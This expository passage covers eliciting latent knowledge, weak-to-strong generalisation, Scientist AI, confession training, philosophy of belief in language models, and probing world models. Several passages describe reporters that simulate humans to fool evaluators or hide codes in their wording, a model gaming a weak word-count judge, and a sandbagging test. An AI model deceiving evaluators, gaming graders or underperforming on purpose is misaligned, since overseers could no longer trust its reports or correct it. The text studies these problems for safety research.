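The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, except that only one leaves a clue on camera. A reporter that mentions tampering only when the clue is visible is probably simulating a human. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they say their argument is far from watertight. Contrast-consistent search, a later method for finding truth in activations, also relies on consistency, between a statement and its negation.

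One prize-winning proposal used a similar idea. It would penalise abrupt changes in the answer between cases in which the predictor's activations are similar. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. The situation barely changes from one attempt to the next, but a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, similar activations can describe very different situations. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the activations only slightly, even though they now describe a very different world.

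### Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state

The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Several entrants began with two situations that look the same on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. Only the direct translator answers differently in the two situations, so the entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

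A reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed, a starting value for generating random-looking numbers. Suppose a person watching the video would be 90% sure the diamond is safe. The reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" whenever the number is below 0.9. Its answers vary with the state and match the person's uncertainty, but it is no more likely to answer "no" when the diamond is missing than when it is safe.

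A larger group of entrants wanted to reward only variation that carries usable information. They proposed training a second AI on a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and rewarding the reporter if its answers helped. A scrambled seed would be hard for the second AI to decode. But the reporter could hide a simple code in the wording of its answers.

Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The breaker then has to find questions whose answers are still unconstrained, such as questions about the far side of the moon, where almost any answer is consistent with the video. Excluding irrelevant questions would remove that example. But when people suspect tampering and cannot confirm it, the answer to whether it occurred is also unconstrained, so the reporter could use that answer to carry the code. The center considered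 this a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

### What the rounds established, and what came next

The breaker found a counterexample to every proposal, but many of the counterexamples share the assumption that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. If so, a simulator can add a random seed or a memorised description of its predictor and still be simpler and faster than the direct translator. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for real networks. Christiano and colleagues expected that a practical attempt would use many of the ideas they had defeated, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

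Later in 2022, the center turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to avoid translation. The aim is to explain why the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond in ordinary cases, and then to check whether the same explanation covers its prediction for a new plan. If the camera will show a diamond for some other reason, the owners can reject the plan without knowing the reason. This requires a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, which much of the center's later theoretical work has tried to supply.

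In OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which stood in for the human evaluator. They measured how much this training closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 gets when trained on correct labels. As a hypothetical example, if the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 scores 80% with correct labels, then scoring 72% with the weak model's labels closes 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. In the experiments, the stronger model usually outperformed the weak one, but the gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chat replies people prefer.

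The results showed that a model does not have to copy its supervisor's errors. They are weaker evidence about human supervisors, as the researchers pointed out, because a model that has read a great deal of human writing may imitate human errors especially easily. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Two later proposals are meant to reduce the effect of the evaluator's errors, one by not training on verdicts about answers and the other by giving the evaluator something easier to judge.

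### Separate variables for claims and facts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a trustworthy system should predict whether a statement is true rather than whether someone would say it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this into a design called Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its predictor gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language, without a separate reporter, and its training data distinguish what people said from what is true.

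Software first sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives the example of a forecast that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data record as fact only that someone made the forecast, and its truth is a latent variable, one the data do not directly record.

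The predictor learns about these variables by using them to explain the records. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for a record, and when the record is that someone claimed x, the proposals must include "x is true". The predictor assigns each proposal a probability. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI, describes training as a search for the underlying facts that best explain both what people said and what others have verified. The loss is zero only when the predictor's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a starting distribution and all the data.

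The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis can illustrate the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose the claim starts at 50%. Articles on the subject assert it 80% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false, because the misconception is popular. The data contain one article that asserts the claim and one set of measurements that shows no effect, a result with a probability of 10% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then

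(0.8 × 0.1) : (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 : 0.54

which is a probability of about 13%. The probability that the next article will assert the claim is 0.13 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.6, or about 63%. This sum has the same form as the one for predicted acceptance, with the article's author in the evaluator's place. The predictor can give both numbers, and the wording of the question determines which one it gives.

The first number depends heavily on the reliability the predictor assigns to the articles. If it assigned them a 90% chance of asserting a true claim and a 10% chance of asserting a false one, the same data would give the claim a probability of 50%, and a second article would raise it to 90%. The predictor also has to learn these reliabilities from the data.

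#### Where judgement still enters

No evaluator scores the predictor's answers, and Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal based on what happens after the system releases an answer. Human judgement affects training earlier, through the rules for sorting the data. In the SmartVault, the software should record that the camera showed a diamond. If it recorded "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a measurement, a faked video would cause it to record a falsehood as fact. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the sorting software but not a finished algorithm, and they recommend checks for the errors they expect it to make.

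Bengio and colleagues' argument is theoretical and includes no measurements from a trained predictor. Much of it depends on whether the variable named "x is true" comes to represent the truth of x, since few records outside mathematics and science state facts directly. They argue that it will, because one fact can explain what many people say in different places and languages, while a variable with some other meaning would explain the data less well.

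The argument is weaker for a shared misconception. "Most people believe x" explains what many people say as well as "x is true" does, and the two explanations differ only where the data contain evidence that does not come from people's opinions, such as the measurements in the example. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption to test. They suggest comparing a model's answers about whether x is true with its answers about who would say so, and checking whether it handles paraphrases and contradictions correctly.

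The design might avoid some of the breaker's counterexamples, because the predictor does part of its reasoning in human language, which needs no translation. But its neural network could still hold information that it never expresses in statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but argue that their safety result does not require a full solution. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it will not lie. Not lying would be enough for some safety purposes, but the model's reports would omit part of what it knows.

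Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, notes two further criticisms of the approach: it may be less technically sound in practice, and it may arrive too late, given how fast the leading systems are advancing and how much is being spent on them. Bengio and colleagues make the second problem worse by specifying that the predictor should not start from an existing language model. However, they think retraining an existing model on sorted data could provide evidence about the approach.

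### Confessions

OpenAI's confession training still uses an evaluator, but has it judge a model's report on its own answer. After answering a user, the model produces a second output that states what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did it, and any uncertainties. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a separate reward for this confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward for its answer and can earn the confession reward by admitting what it did.

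Another language model judges the confession without access to the correct verdict, so the training signal still depends on an evaluator that can make mistakes. Barak and colleagues nevertheless expect honest confessions to get more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating gets more reward on average. Even if the model could also trick the confession judge 50% of the time, it would do better to confess whenever the judge would accept an honest confession more than 50% of the time. The judge should often be that reliable, because the model can show it exactly how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

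To test this, the researchers trained a model against a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One, for example, asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that did not have that many words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers. The same weak judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

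This is good evidence that an evaluator can be weak on a task without being weak on reports about it. But this case is favourable, because anyone can count the words once the model has pointed to the sentence. The SmartVault's owners might have no way to confirm an admission that the diamond is gone. If the judge relied on the video, it would accept the false report more often than the true one, and the confession reward would favour the human simulator.

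Barak and colleagues also used another model to classify confessions from before and after training, on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the bad behaviour as the reason it had failed an objective, and less likely to say that it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

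Such an improvement does not establish that the model became more honest, because a model that moves from "unsure" to a clear admission may only have checked its work more carefully. To test honesty, researchers would need cases in which the untrained model knows what it did and denies it, and would have to show that training removes the denials. Barak and colleagues also found that the trained model's failures to confess were more likely to come from confusion than from intentional misbehaviour. A confession can report only what the model recognises about its own answer, so it will omit any error the model believes to be correct.

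The researchers also gave a monitoring model either the confession, the written reasoning that preceded the answer, or both. On many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, although confessions helped on some. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a list of failed objectives is not designed to reveal. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer every question in the confession honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

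## What would make an internal state a belief, and whose belief it would be

Training a model to report its beliefs makes sense only if it has some. In the knuckle-cracking example, the hypothetical model's stated confidence, decisions and activations each suggested a different probability. Philosophers disagree about which of the three shows what the model believes, and some think it has no beliefs.

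The disagreement is mostly not about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution in attributing consciousness to language models than in attributing beliefs to them. A few theories count a tendency to have certain conscious experiences as part of believing something, but *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it surveys allow agents built on language models to have beliefs.

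### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, start from the premise that we talk about beliefs and desires to explain what people do. They add that having beliefs requires only behaving in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Its internal workings are not directly relevant. To conclude that language models have beliefs, an interpretationist also needs the premise that this kind of explanation works well for them.

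Goldstein and Lederman defend that premise. On their account, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it in *Where is the Mind?*, ChatGPT wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt tells it to pursue. We can test such an account by checking whether a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts what the system does.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. The invented model may warn about knuckle cracking because it thinks harm is likely or just because it is cautious, so its decision fits more than one pair of belief and desire. An interpretationist would choose the pair that better predicts the model's other decisions. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of thresholds, costs and bets is one way to collect those decisions.

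One objection is that a language model only produces text, which may not be enough behaviour to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responding role.

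They take more seriously the objection that a small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see a single goal behind it. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the answers. Some of them would then be lies, and their inconsistency would not be evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

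The SmartVault illustrates the difficulty with explaining a model's answers by a goal of pleasing the user. Suppose the system says that the diamond is safe. It may want to tell the truth and believe the diamond is there, or it may want approval and believe the diamond is gone. Both interpretations predict the same answer. If the evaluator judges only from the video, they also predict the same answer to every later question that the video seems to settle. An interpretationist can make sense of the claim that a model believes something it denies, but would need evidence from something the model does other than answer for approval, such as choosing where to send guards to catch the thief.

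### Belief as an internal state that does a certain job

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing a claim requires an internal state that represents the claim and does what beliefs do, such as combining with other states to guide behaviour. On this view, a language model has beliefs only if it has such states.

Some theories of representation require a state to carry information, as smoke carries information about fire, and others require its structure to match what it represents, as a map's does. The state must also affect what the system does. If researchers find activations that seem to mark "these" as plural in "I ate these", they can test this by changing the activations to mark it as singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all the main conditions for representation.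 They are less sure that any of the representations are beliefs, because a state that guided behaviour in one prompt but not in a similar one would hardly function as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that, to have a belief, a model would have to mark a sentence internally as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and use that mark along with other information to work out what to write. They look for the mark inside the network because researchers can read and edit every activation there, while the behavioural evidence is much more limited than it is for people. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that researchers cannot identify a belief from its internal role without evidence about behaviour.

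On this view, the probe's reading of 10% could be the invented model's degree of belief if the model itself uses the state that the probe reads. If only the probe uses that state, the reading is information about the model, not something the model believes.

### The case that a next-word predictor believes nothing

Herrmann and Levinstein quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting the next token. On this argument, prediction is therefore all the network does, and since predicting a sentence is different from judging whether it is true, the network has no beliefs.

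The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offer a different argument, that text alone cannot connect words to things. They imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus that taps the cable. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is, because it has only ever had access to the messages.

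Other sceptical arguments concern what a model's words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models only transmit what people have written, and find it hard to reconcile with cases where a model seems to refer to something new. However, a speaker may mean nothing by their words and still have beliefs, like someone who reads out French sentences without knowing French.

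Shanahan's argument is weakest where it infers what the network does from what training rewards, because a training goal doesn't determine how a network achieves it. Representing physics could help a network predict a physics textbook, just as the SmartVault's predictor may have to represent the theft to predict the faked video. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein think a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about the source of the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, though they have no firm view on whether it understands catapults. Many current models also take images as input, so the argument from text alone does not apply to them in its original form.

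This reply shows that a next-word predictor could have beliefs, but leaves open whether any existing model does. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a live hypothesis that models track the truth, and accept that talking about a model's beliefs would not be very useful if the model turned out to have no suitable internal state. The sceptic can also point out that tracking the truth does not always help with prediction. To continue a web page about knuckle cracking, a network needs information about what such pages usually claim, but it does not have to represent whether those claims are correct.

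Goldstein and Levinstein offer a counterexample to the objection that models only memorise answers and apply shortcuts. A small network trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for hours on a clock, first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. With much more training, it learned a general method and discarded what it had memorised. The result shows that training on examples can produce more than memorisation, but not that a large model has an internal mark for truth.

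### Is truth what the state is for?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that language models represent the world but doubt that a model with only pretraining has beliefs. Their argument starts from a difference between believing and imagining. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false, but imagining the same thing is not defective for that reason. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for beliefs, though not for every kind of representation.

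The next premise is that the purpose of a pretrained network's internal states is to help it predict text. A state that leads to bad predictions is defective, but a false state that leads to good predictions serves its purpose. Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a network that has built a model of the world. If a simpler, less accurate model predicted the text better, it would not need correcting. Since truth is not the standard for any of these states, none of them is a belief.

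The point about goals and means does not refute this argument, since Hofweber and colleagues agree that true representations may be a means of predicting text. But the argument may be too strong, since it seems to rule out human beliefs as well, which natural selection favoured for their usefulness. On the theories that Goldstein and Levinstein call teleosemantic, a state's function is whatever explains why selection kept it. If training kept certain states because they tracked the truth, tracking the truth could be their function, even though training rewarded prediction.

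Hofweber and colleagues allow that later training can supply the missing standard. Developers can reward truthful answers, connect the model to a camera, or train it on text chosen for its truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding truthful answers has a problem, since human feedback rewards what the evaluator believes to be true.

The difficulty matters for latent knowledge. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. By the same reasoning, a state that training kept because it led to approved answers might represent what evaluators approve, even if the developers wanted it to represent the truth. If evaluators were always right, the training history would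 not clearly favour either description.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to calculate a model's degree of belief in a claim p, for models that have beliefs:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree when someone asks "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that disagree. If the first is 60%, the second is 15% and the remaining 25% goes to replies that avoid the question, the degree of belief is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. They say the formula measures only revealed belief and does not work for models that can lie. In a model trained to give answers that evaluators accept, it would measure the tendency to say "yes" that the evaluators had rewarded.

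### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a state can usefully play the role of a belief, rather than what the state is for. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most questions whose answers the model should know, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Davidson similarly thought that an interpreter has to assume a speaker is right about most things. Someone trying to understand a foreign language would begin with remarks about whether it is raining, not with the speaker's views on monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the state be reasonable given the training data, which a model trained on falsehoods could satisfy, but they thought this would be much harder to test.

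Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, and the true answers to those questions have other things in common. Most Westerners believe them, scientists accept them, and people can easily verify them online. An accurate probe might be detecting any of these properties, so accuracy alone is not enough to show that it detects what the model believes.

*Coherence* requires the state to classify related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Without some coherence, it would be unclear what the model believed, since the answer would depend on the wording. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number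 of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. For the same reason, coherence is too weak by itself, since a complete and consistent description of an imaginary world would pass the test.

*Uniformity* requires the same kind of state, read in the same way, to work for different subjects. This matters in practice because if a method that works for cities and arithmetic also works elsewhere, researchers can use it on questions they cannot answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth differently in each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Uniformity does not guarantee that the state is about truth, because a state that recorded how often a claim appears in print could be equally uniform.

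*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as an agent relies on its beliefs. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then edit its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. This criterion excludes information that is present in the network but doesn't affect anything. But models also use states that are not beliefs, such as those that track whether a noun is plural. Proper use is also hard to define without knowing the model's goals, because true beliefs help an honest model and a deceptive one do very different things.

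### Predicted acceptance can pass all four

Herrmann and Levinstein warn that other properties can coincide with truth on a test set. They do not apply their criteria to predicted acceptance, which is a particularly difficult case because training encourages a model to represent it. The following argument assumes that a model has an internal state recording the probability that an evaluator will accept a claim.

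On settled questions, the state would be accurate. If evaluators accept 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones, the formula for predicted acceptance gives

m = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)

where b is the degree of belief. The two numbers never differ by more than 0.01, so a test on such questions could hardly distinguish them.

The state could also be coherent, even where evaluators are wrong. Suppose one evaluator accepts only the first of two claims, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts both. Each claim then has an acceptance rate of 2/3, while the negation of each has a rate of 1/3, as does the claim that both are true. These rates obey the rules of probability, as acceptance rates always will if each evaluator's verdicts are consistent. Real evaluators sometimes contradict themselves, as some do in the knuckle example. But an evaluator who accepts both a claim and its negation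 must be wrong about one of them, so acceptance and truth already differ in these cases.

The state would not obviously fail on uniformity, since developers can reward accepted answers in every subject. It would also do well on use, because training on evaluators' verdicts rewards a model for relying on a prediction of those verdicts when it chooses an answer. If researchers edited the state so that the model predicted evaluators would reject the claim about umbrellas, the model might recommend the newspaper, the same result they would expect from editing a belief.

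The criteria can therefore rule out that a state represents predicted acceptance only by using cases in which evaluators would accept a false claim or reject a true one. Herrmann and Levinstein's test of accuracy leaves out most of these cases, because it uses well-settled claims that the model ought to get right. Researchers could add misconceptions they know the evaluators share. They could not add a theft that fools everyone, because they would have no correct label to compare with the state.

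Editing the activations is another way to separate a belief from a prediction of what an evaluator will accept, because it can create a disagreement between them. Suppose the diamond is safe and the SmartVault's system reports that it is. Researchers find a state that seems to mark "the diamond is safe" as true, and they switch it to false. If the state is a belief that the system uses widely, both its answer and its other predictions should change, such as whether the owners will be able to sell the diamond next week. If the state only predicts acceptance, the answer may change while the prediction about the sale stays the same. By this test, a state must affect more than the model's answers to meet the criterion of use. Herrmann and Levinstein say that nobody yet has comprehensive tests for use, because researchers understand too little about the overall process by which a model arrives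 at its output.

A state could therefore pass the usual tests because it represents the evaluator's beliefs, without representing the model's own. This argument doesn't show that real models contain such a state.

### The weights, the instance or the speaker

So far "the model" has stood for whatever has the belief, but there are three candidates. One is the set of weights, the numbers that are learned in training and are the same in every conversation. Another is the instance, which is the weights together with the text of one conversation. The third is the simulated speaker, the character or author whose words the model is producing.

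A belief could belong to a model's weights, to the instance running in one conversation, or to a character that instance plays, and the three can differ. Suppose a model's training text describes a harbour bridge that is open to traffic. In one conversation, a user pastes in a reliable notice that the bridge closed yesterday, then asks the model to write as a ferryman in 1900, before anyone had built it. According to the information in the weights, the bridge is open. The instance has read the notice, so it should answer that the bridge is closed. The ferryman believes that there is no bridge.

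Whether we attribute beliefs to the character or to the model instance affects what counts as a lie. If a model slips into a character without being asked and says something false, the character may be sincere even though the statement contradicts what the instance believes.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues, in the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk called *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the weights as what we talk to because they define an abstract function, do not change during a conversation, and produce behaviour that varies too much between conversations to fit one set of beliefs.

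The hardware is no better a candidate for the believer. A data centre in New York might process one message of a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. The comparison supports treating a virtual entity as real even though it has no single physical location. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that focusing on such mechanical questions sidesteps the more interesting ones about what people are interacting with.

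Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about conversations in which the company switches from one model to another. Chalmers identifies the believer with the whole thread, so it survives the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think a new believer takes over, because the models do not share activations. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and later steps could draw on it. If another model took over halfway through, it would receive the words written so far but not that representation, and might end the line with "habit".

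#### Beliefs that depend on the character

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the other existing candidates for the believer, but they add two more based on personas, meaning stable characters that a model can return to. On the first view, a new believer appears whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On the second, a persona is the same believer in every conversation where the model adopts it.

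The second view has the odd consequence that a single believer can believe both a claim and its negation. This would happen if two users each drew the same persona out of a model and told it credible but incompatible things about a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, with separate conversations in place of separate times. The comparison makes the view less strange, but a researcher who wants to know what the model believes about the event would still have to specify which conversation.

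For the question of latent knowledge, it is most natural to attribute the belief to the instance. The degree of belief in the formula for predicted acceptance depends on all the information the model has, including what it has read in the current conversation. The weights alone do not contain what the model has read there, and a character it plays may not be supposed to know it.

Even if the beliefs belong to the instance, they may not be separate from the character's. If a model kept one estimate of the truth and each character only changed how it spoke, researchers might be able to read that estimate whatever the model was saying. The findings that Beckmann and Butlin review are mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates true from false claims, but how claims were classified along it changed with the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models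 playing historical figures largely kept their usual representations of truth. They saw broader changes in models that had become generally malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists in the open model Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led it to claim to be conscious. They edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies, making them more like those of an ordinary assistant, and left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The result is preliminary and concerns how one model describes itself, not its beliefs in general. But it shows that two instances with the same weights and visible text can answer differently because of a persona stored in their activations. A probe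 trained on one persona may therefore need fresh testing on another.

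## Internal world models and their match with human concepts

A network has to represent a belief somehow, whether the belief belongs to the instance or to a persona. The SmartVault argument rests on the assumption that a network can track a situation it never observes directly. Researchers have tested this assumption with board games and other artificial data, because they then know the true state at every step and can compare it with the network's activations.

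### Reading and editing an Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. One player places black discs and the other white, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player needs to know the colour of the discs on the board, and a single move can change the colour of several discs.

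Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one without being given the board, the colours of the pieces or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that start with one particular opening move out of the four possible. On games it could not have memorised, this copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

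They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, but probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. These larger probes got more than 25% wrong on a network with random weights, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from traces of the moves.

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish computing. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

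In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed why the linear probes had done badly. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the direction for "mine" does not consistently represent black. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of squares. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a vector to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

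The network probably uses both its internal representation of the board and a shortcut to predict moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests a shortcut. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

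### Representing uncertainty about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, so these experiments do not show whether a network can represent uncertainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using hidden Markov models, which are processes with several states that an observer cannot see. At each step, the process outputs a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities.

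One of their examples has three states, which we can call A, B and C. State A always outputs 0 and moves to B. State B always outputs 1 and moves to C. State C outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A. An observer who knows these rules but not the current state starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 1. State A never outputs a 1, B always does, and C does half the time, so B is twice as likely as C to have produced it. Since B moves to C and C moves to A, the observer now gives C a probability of 2/3 and A a probability of 1/3. If the second token is 0, the weight for A is 1/3 × 1 and the weight for C is 2/3 × 1/2, which are equal. A moves to B and C moves to A, so the process is now in A or B with a probability of 1/2 each.

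The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the row of probabilities for the states before the observer sees token x, and η′ is the row afterwards. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of outputting x and moving from the first to the second. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new weights, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

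Each row of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. After the tokens 1, 0, the point is halfway along the edge between A and B. After 0, 1, it is at the corner for C. Both points give a 50% chance that the next token is 1, in the first case because the observer doesn't know whether the state is A or B, and in the second because C's output is random. But if the next token is 1, the observer at the corner knows that a 0 will follow, while the other observer gives 0 a 50% chance. A network that only has to predict the next token can therefore predict later tokens better if it keeps the two points distinct.

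Shai and colleagues call these points belief states, but they are the beliefs of an ideal observer, and it is a separate question whether a network represents them. To find out, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of such processes. They calculated the ideal observer's point b for every input and looked for a linear map from the activations a:

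b ≈ Wa + c

For one process with three hidden states, the ideal observer's points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Applying the map to the network's 64-dimensional activations produced the same fractal. The fractal still appeared when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which point belonged to which input.

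In another process, many different points give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the points recovered from the activations closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's points (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token.

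These results are good evidence that a network can represent probabilities for something it never observes. But the processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the points to update their predictions.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can contain readable information about a state and still treat the same state inconsistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi trips in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks nearly always chose legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations.

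Legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model, as another of their examples shows. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested continuations beyond the next step. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test compares routes that lead to different situations. It takes the continuations that are legal after one route but not the other, and measures the fraction that the network also allows after only that route. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

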